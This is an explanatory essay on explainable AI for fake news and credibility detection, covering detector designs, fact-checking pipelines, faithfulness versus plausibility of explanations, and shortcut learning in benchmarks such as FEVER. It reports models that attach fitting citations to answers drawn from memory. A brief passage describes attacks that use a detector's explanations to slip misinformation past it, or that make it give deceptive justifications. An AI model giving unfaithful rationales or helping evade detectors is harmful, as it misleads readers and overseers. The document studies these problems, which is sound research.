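# Explainable AI for judging the credibility of news: the research agenda and its open problems

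## What a fake news detector does and what explaining it means

A fake news detector is an AI system that takes a claim, a social media post or a news article and judges its truth or credibility. This verdict may be a label, such as "false" or "mostly true", or a score on a scale. Explainable AI is the area of machine learning research that tries to give people reasons for a model's outputs. These reasons matter for news because a reader who doubts a bare label has nothing to check, and a journalist can hardly publish one without supporting reasons. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, observed that justification is an important part of a journalist's fact-check, but that few automated systems at the time provided any. Later surveys have continued to call for systems that justify their verdicts.

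### Fake news, misinformation and credibility

"Fake news" has a narrow sense and a wide one. Lazer, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *The science of fake news*, use the narrow sense, "fabricated information that mimics the output of the news media in form" but lacks the editorial process and intent of a real newsroom. Because this definition depends on how the publisher works, they recommend judging publishers rather than single stories. *Combating Fake News* (2019), a survey of detection methods, uses the wide sense, which covers any false information that spreads through media, whatever the motive. This includes a genuine photograph with a false caption but not satire.

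The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* avoids the term "fake news" as inadequate and increasingly politicised, and classifies content by falseness and harm. Misinformation is false content shared without meaning harm, disinformation is false content shared by someone who knows it is false and wants to do harm, and malinformation is genuine material shared to do harm, such as leaked private messages. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of regulation, keeps the three terms but counts misleading content along with false content. Experts disagree about whether the definition of misinformation should include intent. Of the 150 academics who answered *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, 43% preferred "false and misleading information", and 30% preferred the same words with the condition that it is spread unintentionally. Detection research mostly leaves intent out, as *Large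 Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does. That is probably the practical choice, since the text a detector receives seldom reveals what its author intended.

The difference between truth and credibility matters more for explanation. A claim's truth depends on the world, whereas credibility is how far a text or source deserves belief, given what one can observe about it. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, describe credibility assessment as detecting small signals (bias, persuasion techniques, logical fallacies, factuality) and then combining them into a score. They add that content can lack credibility without being false. For example, an anonymous post in capital letters may be right about a factory fire. Credible sources can also make mistakes, as when a careful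 newspaper gets the number of injured wrong.

Research often confuses the reputation of an outlet with the truth of its stories. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, point out that many studies count a post as misinformation if it links to a website with a poor reputation. This misses every false post without a link. It also assumes that unreliable outlets publish only falsehoods, but deception often doesn't work that way. Allied guidance from the Second World War, for example, told propagandists never to tell a lie that the audience could discover. A detector trained on such labels learns to recognise disreputable outlets rather than to tell true stories from false ones.

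Some tools are designed to measure something other than truth. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) uses a language model to score each text on 19 features, including emotional language, a secretive enemy and appeals to what everyone believes. A simple statistical formula then turns the scores into a risk index from 0 to 100. On 153 texts held back for testing, the tool reached an F1 score of about 0.79 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1). One of the 19 scores is the language model's direct impression of whether the text is false or misleading, so the index still depends partly on a judgment about truth.

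### What detectors look at

Detectors draw on the text, on its spread and the comments it attracts, and on outside evidence.

Text-based methods look for telltale wording. Srba and colleagues cite an analysis of articles by Jayson Blair, the *New York Times* reporter who invented stories. His false articles were less dense in information and less confidently worded than the real ones. The analysis covers only one reporter, and Spitale and Germani warn that style-based detectors often fit the quirks of a particular dataset and fail on new topics.

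Some methods use data on how an item spreads, such as who shared it and what people commented. Among the systems that Kotonya and Toni surveyed, one by Lu and Li combined a tweet with its chain of retweets and the profiles of the people who retweeted it. Another, by Shu and colleagues, linked sentences in an article to readers' comments that seemed to explain what was wrong with those sentences, and assumed that the commenters were trustworthy. Rewording an article does little to fool such methods. But they need time for a pattern of sharing to build up, and by then many people have seen the item.

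Methods that use outside evidence compare the claim with an encyclopedia, earlier fact-checks or the web. They do well on claims that someone has already checked and badly on new ones. Srba and colleagues also list source-based methods, which judge an item by the record of the outlet or account that published it.

The information a detector uses limits what its explanations can contain. A detector that uses only writing style can point to words, and one that uses only sharing patterns can point to accounts or comments. To explain why a claim is wrong, a system needs evidence about the subject of the claim.

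### From trained classifiers to models that search

The early detectors were trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples which features go with which label. Kotonya and Toni describe a 2017 system by Hassan and colleagues that fed features such as parts of speech and sentiment to standard statistical methods. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) describes the later move to neural networks with attention, a mechanism that gives some words more weight than others, then to BERT, a language model trained on general text before being trained for fact-checking, and finally to large language models. In 2018 the organisers of FEVER, a dataset of about 185,000 claims drawn from Wikipedia, ran a competition in which the best of 24 entries got a little over 60% of verdicts right.

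By 2024 large language models dominated the field. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), a competition on real-world claims, drew 21 teams, and the winner scored 63% on the organisers' measure. Most of the leading systems did much better on claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted than on claims where it was conflicting or insufficient. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes the next year's rules, which required openly available models and less than a minute per claim, and gave credit for a verdict only if the evidence behind it passed a quality threshold. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems in this second competition still did poorly on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, with none scoring above 0.1 on them.

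Wei and colleagues describe how people now build these detectors. Some prompt a language model for a verdict, and others train it further on labelled examples. Many use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. More elaborate designs split the job among several agents, with one to analyse the claim, one to find evidence, one to reach the verdict and one to write the explanation.

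### One claim through the pipeline

The fact-checking pipeline has four steps: choosing a claim, retrieving evidence, reaching a verdict and explaining the verdict. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), the plan for a set of competitions in this area, adds a fifth, which is searching for earlier fact-checks of the same claim.

Pavlíček and colleagues followed individual claims through such a system, built around one fairly small open model. One claim, from the FEVER dataset, is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. Because the dataset supplies the claim, the system doesn't have to select one. The basic version of the system runs two searches, one ranking passages by the words they share with the claim and the other by similarity of meaning. It merges the rankings by giving each passage 1/(60 + *r*) points for every list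 it appears in, where *r* is its position in that list counted from zero, and adding up the points. Another model then re-scores at most 40 passages against the claim, and the system keeps no more than eight.

For Labor Day, the search worked and returned the sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The language model acting as judge then had to fill in a structured reply with a verdict, a stance for each passage and a written justification. It marked the passage as refuting the claim and concluded in its justification that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as the verdict.

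Finally, ordinary program code checks the reply against fixed rules. One rule accepts "supported" only if the judge has marked at least one passage as supporting, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. No passage met this condition, so the program replaced the verdict with "not enough information". The final answer was wrong, although the system had found the right evidence and the model had described it correctly.

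This case was not unusual. In the setting where evidence was easy to find, the basic system answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that had a definite answer. For 33 of them, the judge had the complete evidence. It gave no definite verdict in 15 of these cases, and the rules overturned its definite verdict in the other 18. Search still matters, because the same system's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when it had to search the full source collections.

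In the Labor Day case, the model's prose explains well why the claim is false, and a reader might well learn from it. But it doesn't explain why the system answered "not enough information", because that answer came from a rule and a mismatch between two fields.

### Explaining one verdict, explaining the model

An explanation can cover a single verdict or the model as a whole. FakeSpotter shows the difference fairly cleanly. Its last step multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The list of weights explains how that step treats every text, while the amount that each score added for one particular post explains one verdict. (Neither explains why the language model gave the post a high score for emotional language in the first place.)

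Every system that Kotonya and Toni surveyed in 2020 explained individual verdicts. The explanations covered only one stage of the pipeline, the comparison of the claim with the evidence, and none explained why the system had chosen that evidence. The audit by Pavlíček and colleagues follows the evidence from stage to stage, but it is a diagnostic for people who build such systems and would mean little to a newspaper reader.

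Kotonya and Toni also separate interpretability from explainability. A model is interpretable if it gives people a way to analyse how it reaches decisions, even if only specialists can use it. A table of attention weights qualifies, though most readers could do nothing with it. A model is explainable if it provides a rationale, such as the full set of rules that a fact-checking program applied to a claim. In their view, readable explanations depend on interpretations, but an interpretation alone is not enough. Other researchers treat the two words as synonyms.

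### Faithful, plausible, grounded

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier papers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, and an explanation can be very plausible even when the model is wrong. Describing systems that retrieve evidence requires a third term, groundedness, which is how well the evidence supports the statements in the explanation. Some papers also call this faithfulness, which causes a lot of confusion.

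Suppose a detector labels an article false that has the headline "They are POISONING your children's water". The detector explains this verdict with a paragraph from the water authority's published test results, which gives figures, refers to the laboratory report and shows lead well below the legal limit. This explanation is grounded, because the laboratory report supports every figure in it, and plausible, because most people would accept it as a reason to disbelieve the article. But the detector based its verdict on the headline. Its training data contained many false stories with capital letters and alarming verbs, and it had learned to use these features as a shortcut. The explanation is unfaithful because the test results didn't affect the verdict, which stays the same when they are removed but changes to "true" when the same article has a sober headline.

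The verdict in this example happens to be right, so the problem is easy to miss. But the detector would also label a real contamination story false if its headline were equally lurid, and a reader who believes the detector checks laboratory results would have little reason to suspect a mistake. If the detector had reported "capital letters in the headline", the explanation would have been faithful but unpersuasive, and the reader would have known not to rely on the detector.

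An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model, so the two have to be tested separately. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by whether an explanation looks right, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect perfect faithfulness to be out of reach, and would rather measure degrees of it.

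The water example is invented, but real systems also give explanations that are grounded without being faithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied language models that cite documents in their answers. They found that up to 57% of the citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had drawn its answer from prior knowledge and then attached a suitable source. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, found a similar problem in fact-checking. They repeatedly deleted the sentences a model cited for its verdict and asked it again. A model that depended on the evidence should soon have answered "not enough information", but off-the-shelf models often kept their verdict, with a new and irrelevant citation or none at all. A single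 deletion proves little, since another sentence in the document may support the claim just as well. Because verdicts survived repeated deletions, Deng and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on what they had memorised in training than on the evidence they were given.

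## What the surveys ask researchers to work on

Surveys of fake news detection often list the need for better explanations among the field's open problems. Hakak, Shahid and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Dissemination of Fake News*, review recent developments across the field, while other surveys concentrate on explanation. Nearly everyone agrees that explanations should be user-friendly, but the surveys differ on who the user is, what an explanation should contain and how to judge its quality. Some of their requests have changed since language models began to write fluent explanations.

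### Three dimensions of interpretability

Mohseni, Ragan and Hu (2019), in *Open Issues in Combating Fake News*, start with the people who need the explanation. They use "interpretability" broadly and divide it into three dimensions: algorithmic interpretability, human interpretability and supporting evidence.

Algorithmic interpretability is the degree to which machine learning experts can visualise a model's parameters and inspect its behaviour, for instance by measuring how much each feature of an article contributed to the verdict. They can use this to debug and tune the model, and to check whether it treats different speakers and topics fairly. An engineer might find, for example, that a detector gives a lower rating to every article that quotes a particular politician. This would matter to the engineer, but a table of weights showing it would mean little to someone deciding whether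 to share an article.

Human interpretability serves end users, who need understandable accounts of how the system works and why it made a particular decision. Mohseni and colleagues expect such explanations to increase users' trust and help people and machines perform better together. They also note that these explanations let researchers evaluate systems in new ways, by measuring whether users understand the system, find the explanation useful, trust the system and do better at the task.

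Supporting evidence is accurate information about the news event that bears on whether the story is true. Mohseni and colleagues consider it essential. In their view, a detector that relies on writing style or sharing patterns can pick out suspicious items but is an incomplete solution until someone checks the facts. They are less convincing about where the evidence should come from. They suggest the detector's training data or a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts stored as links between people, places and things. A knowledge graph may well contain a fact that settles a claim. But an old false story about a flood, taken from the training data, is not evidence about today's flood and can at best help a user see what the detector has learned.

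This scheme doesn't require the three dimensions to agree. A company could give its engineers the model's weights, its users a friendly paragraph and everyone a link to a good source, even if neither the paragraph nor the source had anything to do with the verdict. Mohseni and colleagues wrote before Jacovi and Goldberg separated faithfulness from plausibility, and they don't discuss this possibility.

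### Explaining the news feed

Mohseni and colleagues also want platforms to explain the news feed, the stream of items that an algorithm selects for each user. One of their proposals is to build credibility checks into the feed. The platform would rate the source of a post, flag deceptive language or clickbait, and explain these assessments to the reader. It would leave the post up so that readers could make up their own minds. These checks would also work faster than methods based on sharing patterns.

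Mohseni and colleagues also propose explaining why a user is seeing a particular item. The platform could show its model of the user's preferences, the attributes of the item that led to the recommendation and any filters it has applied. Without this, they argue, users may believe they have access to all the available news when they see only a small part of it. A reader who learns that a story appeared because they had clicked on ten similar ones has a reason to look for other coverage, though the explanation doesn't help them judge whether the story is true.

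Mohseni and colleagues admit that transparency is not a complete solution, but suggest that it could eliminate echo chambers, the closed groups in which people reinforce one another's views. They do not test this, and it seems optimistic. Knowing why a feed is one-sided does not make it less so unless the platform gives users a way to change it. To support oversight of platforms, Wei and colleagues (2026) want systems that label, downrank or ignore posts to keep a record of how they made those decisions.

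### Eight properties of a good explanation

In 2020, Kotonya and Toni compared the explanations from ten explainable fact-checking systems against eight desirable properties. They took seven of these properties from Sokol and Flach's general list of requirements for machine learning explanations, and added impartiality based on the journalism literature.

| Property | What it means for a fact-checking explanation | Systems credited, out of ten |
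|---|---|---|
| Actionable | It helps the reader take a next step, for example by correcting the claim or naming credible sources that counter it | 0 |
| Causal | It comes from a full causal model of how inputs lead to verdicts, and can show what would have changed the verdict | 0 |
| Chronological | It takes account of when the statement was made and what information was available then | 0 |
| Coherent | It is consistent with what the reader already knows, or at least with the laws of nature | 3 |
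| Context-full | It appears with enough context for the reader to understand it fully | 10 |
| Interactive | Users can give the system feedback | 2 |
| Impartial | Partisan language and opinion in the evidence have not influenced it | 2 |
| Parsimonious | It gives all the necessary information with as little redundant text as possible | 7 |

The main finding is that no system offered corrections, used a causal model or took account of timing. Without corrections, a reader who learned that a figure was wrong did not learn the right one. Taking account of timing is one of the principles of the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. If a minister correctly quotes the latest unemployment figure in January and the statistics office revises it in March, a system that ignores dates might call the minister's statement false and cite the revised figure in support.

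The other scores deserve less weight because Kotonya and Toni asked only whether a system's design had addressed a property, not how well. All ten systems met the context criterion because they presented their explanations alongside the claim or other input. Two systems got credit for impartiality because they produced facts and rules instead of sentences, although Kotonya and Toni say that no system explicitly considered the property.

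Their treatment of coherence is odder. They ruled out explanations based on attention or generated text as "non-deterministic", except for those from their own text generator, for which they had defined measures of coherence. But a trained attention network normally gives the same weights each time it processes the same text. Giving the same answer every time also doesn't make a method coherent, since that answer can still contradict what the reader knows.

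Coherence with the reader's beliefs is also a doubtful goal in this field. Someone who is sure that a vaccine contains microchips will find an explanation more coherent if it allows for the microchips. Kotonya and Toni recognise that the property is subjective and use consistency with natural laws instead. This avoids the problem but is a very weak test, since most false political claims break no law of nature.

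Faithfulness is missing from the list. The causal property comes closest, because a causal account of the verdict would have to describe what the model did with its inputs. But an explanation could be short, impartial and full of useful corrections, and so have several of the other properties, without any connection to how the system reached its verdict.

Those ten systems date from 2017 to 2020, and at least one of the gaps has narrowed since. According to Wei and colleagues, detectors built on language models can produce corrective responses, as well as written reasons and explanations that combine text with images.

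### Three directions for research

Kotonya and Toni also set out three directions for future work, which have aged better than the scores.

Kotonya and Toni want systems to explain why a claim cannot be verified. Many datasets include a label such as "not enough information", which on its own is even less informative than "false". The reader can't tell whether the system found nothing, found sources that disagreed or looked in the wrong place. The explanation they propose would describe the evidence that exists, why it is insufficient and what missing evidence would have allowed a verdict. This was difficult for the systems they studied, which generally built explanations from their inputs, because the inputs don't include missing evidence. Systems based on logical rules came closest, since their rules could count for or against a claim, but people needed something more readable. Entrants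 in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition still did poorly on claims without enough evidence, and a system that seldom recognises such claims can't explain why they are unverifiable.

Another direction is to explain every stage of the fact-checking pipeline, including how early decisions affect later ones. If the search missed the crucial document, the ten systems gave readers only a sensible explanation of the wrong evidence. As a basis for this work, Kotonya and Toni suggest research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. A dataset with explanations already existed for this task. The suggestion is slightly odd, because comparing sentences is the one stage that existing systems did explain. The 2026 audit by Pavlíček and colleagues is closer to the goal of explaining the whole pipeline.

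Their last request is for common measures of explanation quality. The developers of five of the ten systems had asked people to assess the explanations. Only Yang and colleagues, who built XFake, had considered the age, gender and education of the people they asked. Nobody had evaluated the explanations of some other systems. In two cases, researchers reported that a new explainable system had beaten an older one, but they had compared the accuracy of the systems' verdicts, not the quality of their explanations.

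Kotonya and Toni would like fact-checking to have standard measures, as machine translation and text summarisation do. The best-known measures in those fields count how many words and phrases a machine's text shares with a human-written one. In fact-checking, the natural text to compare against would be a published fact-check, but a model's justification could resemble it closely and still give none of the model's own reasons. Such a measure would be useful for judging how an explanation reads, but faithfulness would need a separate test.

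### Faithfulness and claims nobody has checked

In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) judge explanations by how readable, plausible and faithful they are, and find that none of the three families of methods they consider is satisfactory.

Explanations based on attention weights are hard for non-experts to understand. They also may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, since researchers can sometimes delete heavily weighted words without changing it. Logical rules are much better because a person can follow and check them directly. However, they work only for claims with a simple subject, relation and object, such as "London is a city in the UK", and only where the knowledge base contains the relevant facts. Written justifications cover far more claims and are easier to read, but the reason a model gives may fit the verdict without having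 influenced it. Models that compose new sentences can also make things up.

Guo and colleagues raise a more practical problem with the justifications of that period. Few datasets contained explanations by journalists, so developers turned to published fact-checking articles. One system, by Atanasova and colleagues, produced its justification by summarising the article about the claim. This can't work for a new claim, because nobody has written the article yet, and if an article does exist, the reader could read that instead.

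Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) make the same complaint four years later in *Show Me the Work*, for which they interviewed professional fact-checkers about the explanations they need. They point out that summaries depend on an existing fact-check, rules on an existing knowledge base, and explanations by comparison on similar examples that people have already labelled, so all are of limited use for unseen claims. They also cite an analysis of research articles on automated fact-checking, which found that only 31% of papers that aimed to automate the process included any method for retrieving evidence, while 81% relied solely on classifying claims. Guo and colleagues had already warned that a system which considers no explicit evidence cannot produce a justification, and on these figures much of the research was building such systems.

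### Gaps in what detectors explain

Several surveys classify existing methods and look for gaps. *A Survey on Explainable Fake News Detection* (Mishima and Yamana, 2022) reviews models, datasets, evaluation techniques and ways of visualising explanations, then discusses possible improvements.

Athira, Kumar and Chacko (2022), in *Towards Smart Fake News Detection Through Explainable AI*, compared about a dozen approaches and found that most drew their explanations from the text of the news item. A few also used readers' comments, patterns in friendship networks or the way a story spread. None used images, although other detectors had begun to combine images with text. This gap matters because highlighting words in a false caption doesn't show why the caption is wrong for the photograph. Athira and colleagues were building a detector to fill the gap, and by 2026 Wei and colleagues were describing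 explanations that cover both text and images as an established kind of output.

*A systematic survey on explainable AI applied to fake news detection* (Athira, Kumar and Chacko, 2023), a longer survey by the same team, sorts the research from four perspectives and lists unexplored topics under each. The perspectives are the features the detector uses, the type of explanation, the type of "explainee" (the person who receives it) and the measure used to evaluate it. Treating the explainee separately is helpful because it makes developers decide whom an explanation is for before they choose its form. Athira and colleagues think the critical advantage of explanations is that they can reveal bias and discrimination in detectors. This mainly benefits developers and auditors, since a reader who sees one verdict at a time is unlikely to notice a bias.

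*Decoding Fake News and Hate Speech* (Ngueajio, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) surveys explainable AI techniques for both problems. Many of the same tools apply to each, but they help readers less with fake news. Most readers will understand why a post was labeled hate speech if the detector highlights a slur. But when it labels a post about school closures as false, highlighting the word "closed" doesn't tell them whether the schools are open.

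### Breaking the verdict into signals

Srba and colleagues propose that detectors give readers a credibility score and the individual signals behind it instead of a single label, which would leave less to explain. They think this suits cases where the truth is hard to establish. They also think it fits the way journalists and fact-checkers work and leaves the final judgement to a person.

Srba and colleagues reviewed 175 papers and found two groups of researchers who take little notice of each other. One group combines signals into a credibility score, but mostly uses shallow signals, such as the number of hashtags, and simple weighting schemes. The other detects more interesting signals, such as logical fallacies, but often doesn't mention that its results could feed into such a score. Few datasets contain both an overall credibility rating and ratings of individual signals, and annotators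 often disagree about the signals because many are subjective.

Even with better data, each signal, such as "this article uses a persuasion technique", would still be a model's verdict that somebody might want explained. But people can check these smaller verdicts more easily. A reader can judge whether a sentence is loaded, for example, but not whether 0.34 is the right credibility score for an article.

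Srba and colleagues are also optimistic about language models. They argue that because these models can write out detailed reasons for a prediction, experts can compare the reasons with other information, catch mistakes and avoid relying too much on the model. (They call these written reasons "interpretable" and associate "explainable" with methods for analysing a model's intermediate states, which is nearly the reverse of Kotonya and Toni's usage.) Their argument seems right when the written reasons contain an error that an expert can spot, but it is weaker when the reasons are sound and the model didn't use them, because the expert will then find nothing wrong.

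### What language models added to the agenda

Some requests recur in the surveys from 2019 to 2026. Mohseni and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all want verdicts to be backed by evidence. Nearly every survey also calls for better evaluation in some form.

Groundedness became more urgent once models began writing their own explanations. A highlight can give a false impression of what influenced the model, but the highlighted words do appear in the text, whereas a written justification can contain a statement that no source supports. Wei and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation may persuade people even when it has no basis in the retrieved evidence. They therefore list several things to measure besides label accuracy, including whether the evidence is sufficient, the explanation is factually consistent and the stated rationale is faithful.

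Wei and colleagues also ask for systems that people can audit. When several agents share the work of checking a claim, errors can enter in many places. They want such systems to record their key decisions, so that investigators can work out why a system labelled a true story false, acted too late or accepted planted evidence. They also recommend monitoring after release and human review of ambiguous or high-impact cases. Kotonya and Toni make a similar request when they ask for an explanation of every stage, but Wei and colleagues want the records for investigators who examine a system after something has gone wrong.

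Openness carries a risk that the earlier surveys hardly considered. Wei and colleagues describe attacks in which people use a detector's explanations to rewrite misinformation until it gets through, and attacks meant to make a system produce a deceptive justification. Srba and colleagues discuss the related worry that publishing credibility tools will help propagandists, and reply that secrecy offers little protection because propagandists can build their own tools. This is a reasonable defence of publishing research, but it applies less well to a detector in daily use on a large platform, since detailed explanations of that detector's verdicts would give attackers information they could not get from a tool they built themselves.

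### Whom explanations are for, and what they should do

Mohseni and colleagues separate experts from end users and expect the two groups to need different things. Kotonya and Toni focus mainly on text that people without technical training can read. Srba and colleagues would offer media professionals and the general public the same breakdown into signals. Wei and colleagues propose audit records for the people who run or oversee the system.

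Most of these surveys say little about the publisher whose story receives the label. Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami (2025), in *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout*, argue that developers have a responsibility to media organisations as well as to users. They suggest publishing explanations or traceable justifications so that others can examine and debate the decisions, but they consider how best to meet these obligations an open question. A newspaper that wants to contest a "false" label would need to know which claim the system rejected, on what evidence and when, which is more detail than most readers would want beside a headline.

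Aïmeur and colleagues also insist that verdicts must not vary with the audience, since a false claim about vaccines is false for everyone. Explanations can still differ between audiences, but this makes them harder to check, because outsiders would have to confirm that the two sentences shown to a reader and the two pages given to a publisher describe the same decision.

The surveys also disagree about how explanations should affect people's trust. Mohseni and colleagues want explanations to increase trust. Athira and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, want transparency to keep users from trusting detectors too much, but also observe that a system is easier to trust when it explains itself. Srba and colleagues hope for both more trust and less over-reliance. These aims are compatible only if explanations make people more confident in correct verdicts and less confident in wrong ones. An explanation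 that made every verdict more convincing would increase trust but worsen over-reliance.

Srba and colleagues cite research suggesting that members of the public, even with help from their peers, cannot tell when an AI system's credibility indicators are wrong. They ask developers to state how accurate a system is likely to be, what it is for and where it fails. Developers could do this without solving any of the harder problems of explanation.

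### The objection that developers chose the criteria

Warren and colleagues object that Kotonya and Toni's eight properties reflect what developers intuitively consider a satisfactory explanation rather than what the people who might use one need. They see this as part of a wider gap between research on automated fact-checking and the work of fact-checkers. Researchers have seldom tested explanations on professionals, and have recruited most participants from the general public in a few Western countries.

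The objection is largely fair. Kotonya and Toni consulted the literature on journalism, and their concern with timing and impartiality reflects how fact-checkers work. But most of their list came from general research on machine learning, and reading about fact-checkers is a poor substitute for asking them. Srba and colleagues, who include staff of the news agency Agence France-Presse, describe a similar problem with data. Computer scientists and linguists labelled most existing datasets without actively involving media professionals, who may have different ideas about what counts as credible.

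Starting with developers' criteria still has some merit. Warren and colleagues themselves accept that the eight properties are useful to researchers developing basic techniques. A definite list, even a rough one, made it possible to notice that none of ten systems offered a correction. People also find it hard to judge a kind of explanation they have never seen, so somebody has to build the first examples from a guess.

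User research is also limited because users can't judge, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, whether an explanation is faithful. A fact-checker can report that it is clear, relevant and quick to use, but if researchers included only the qualities that users could assess, they would leave out faithfulness, which would harm users.

Warren and colleagues' interviews with ten professional fact-checkers on five continents give some indication of how well developers had guessed what fact-checkers want. The fact-checkers wanted explanations that trace the model's reasoning, refer to specific evidence and point out uncertainty and gaps in the information. Kotonya and Toni had anticipated much of this in their research directions, where they asked for explanations of every stage and of missing evidence. Their eight properties anticipated less of it, and none of them mentions uncertainty.

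## What detectors base their verdicts on

The surveys call for verdicts backed by evidence, but a detector may not use all the evidence it receives. Several research teams have tested this by withholding part of the input and checking whether the verdicts get worse, and sometimes they don't. In those cases, an explanation that cites the withheld evidence misdescribes how the detector reached its verdict, even if every statement in the explanation is true.

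### Verdicts without the claim

In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Lima (2021) expected that a model that really compares a claim with evidence would do better with both than with either alone. The claim often lacks the information needed to judge it, and the evidence alone doesn't show which claim is being judged.

Hansen and colleagues used 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes, both American fact-checking sites. The evidence for each claim was the snippets, or short extracts, from the top ten Google results for the claim's text, excluding any from the site that had published the fact-check. They trained a simple model that counts words, an older type of neural network, and BERT, each in three versions that received the claim alone, the snippets alone, or both.

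On PolitiFact, BERT had a macro F1 of 0.282 with only the claim, 0.359 with only the evidence and 0.292 with both. The F1 score for one label, such as "half true", is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision (of the claims given that label, the share that should have it) and *R* is recall (of the claims that should have it, the share that got it). Macro F1 is the unweighted average over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On Snopes, where 64% of the claims are "false", a program that always answered "false" would usually be right, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.16 because it would score zero on the other four labels. PolitiFact has six labels of more similar size, and random guessing would score about 0.17. All three versions of BERT did better than that, so they had learned something, but none was good.

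The best version of the model was given only the search results for each claim, without the claim itself. Hansen and colleagues infer that a claim's truth somehow affects its search results. Perhaps searching for an invented quotation brings up more gossip sites than searching for a real one, and the model learns to recognize the typical results for false claims.

Searches for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same pages. A model that sees only those pages, and not the claim, would give both claims the same verdict and be wrong about one of them. If it called the second claim false and cited a page of satellite measurements, the explanation would be correct about the earth but would misrepresent how the model reached its verdict, because the model never saw the claim.

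Hansen and colleagues also removed the snippets step by step from the models that received both inputs. The word-counting model and the older neural network quickly got worse, while BERT hardly changed. On PolitiFact, the word-counting model and BERT had nearly the same macro F1 with both inputs (0.304 and 0.292), even though the word-counting model depended heavily on the snippets and BERT barely used them. The same list of snippets would therefore be a much less faithful explanation of BERT's verdicts than of the word-counting model's.

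The Snopes results are less striking. BERT's macro F1 was between 0.31 and 0.32 whichever inputs it received. Its accuracy was highest with both inputs, at 56%, but always answering "false" would have been more accurate.

### Attempts to make the claim matter

In a follow-up, *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) suspected that BERT was responding to the emotional tone of the snippets. They tried to flatten the tone by keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives, by deleting very common words, and by rewriting the text in a more or less formal style. They also built a version of BERT with extra inputs for the strength of eight emotions. To judge each remedy, they subtracted the macro F1 with evidence alone from the macro F1 with both claim and evidence. A positive difference meant that the claim had helped.

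Without any remedy, the difference on Snopes was −0.003. Keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives raised it to 0.046 and raised the score with both inputs from 0.295 to 0.340. On PolitiFact, the difference stayed negative with every remedy tested. The best combination, which kept the same three parts of speech and also deleted common words, narrowed it from −0.038 to −0.003.

Kelk and colleagues take the narrower gaps as a sign that the models had begun to depend on the claim. But the gap also narrows when the evidence-only model gets worse, and this accounts for most of the change in that PolitiFact result. The score with evidence alone fell by 0.027, while the score with both inputs rose by only 0.008. The remedy removed something the evidence-only model had relied on, but it did little to make the full model use the claim. The emotion-based version had the highest scores with both inputs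 on both datasets. This supports the suspicion that emotion helps predict the label, but giving a model more information about emotion doesn't address its reliance on emotion.

### Wording that gives away the label

In FEVER, the dataset of claims drawn from Wikipedia, the shortcut is to predict the label from the claim alone. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims without any evidence. It got 61.7% of the labels right, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer, and came within about eight percentage points of a leading system that used the evidence.

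The cause was the way people had written the false claims. Annotators often made a true sentence false by negating it, so negative phrases became a clue. In the training data, 83% of the appearances of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 90% of those of "yet to". To find such phrases, Schuster and colleagues ranked them by local mutual information:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) · log( *p*(*l*|*w*) / *p*(*l*) )

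Here *p*(*w*, *l*) is how often phrase *w* occurs with label *l*, *p*(*l*|*w*) is the share of the phrase's appearances that have that label, and *p*(*l*) is the label's overall share. The first factor keeps very rare phrases from topping the list. One of the top ten phrases for refuted claims contains the word "incapable", as does the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. A classifier that had learned this pattern could label that claim correctly without any information about the holiday.

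Some of the 61.7% accuracy might instead reflect general knowledge that BERT had picked up from Wikipedia. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only model twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Using random ones lowered accuracy only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so they concluded that such knowledge was not the main reason claim-only models did well.

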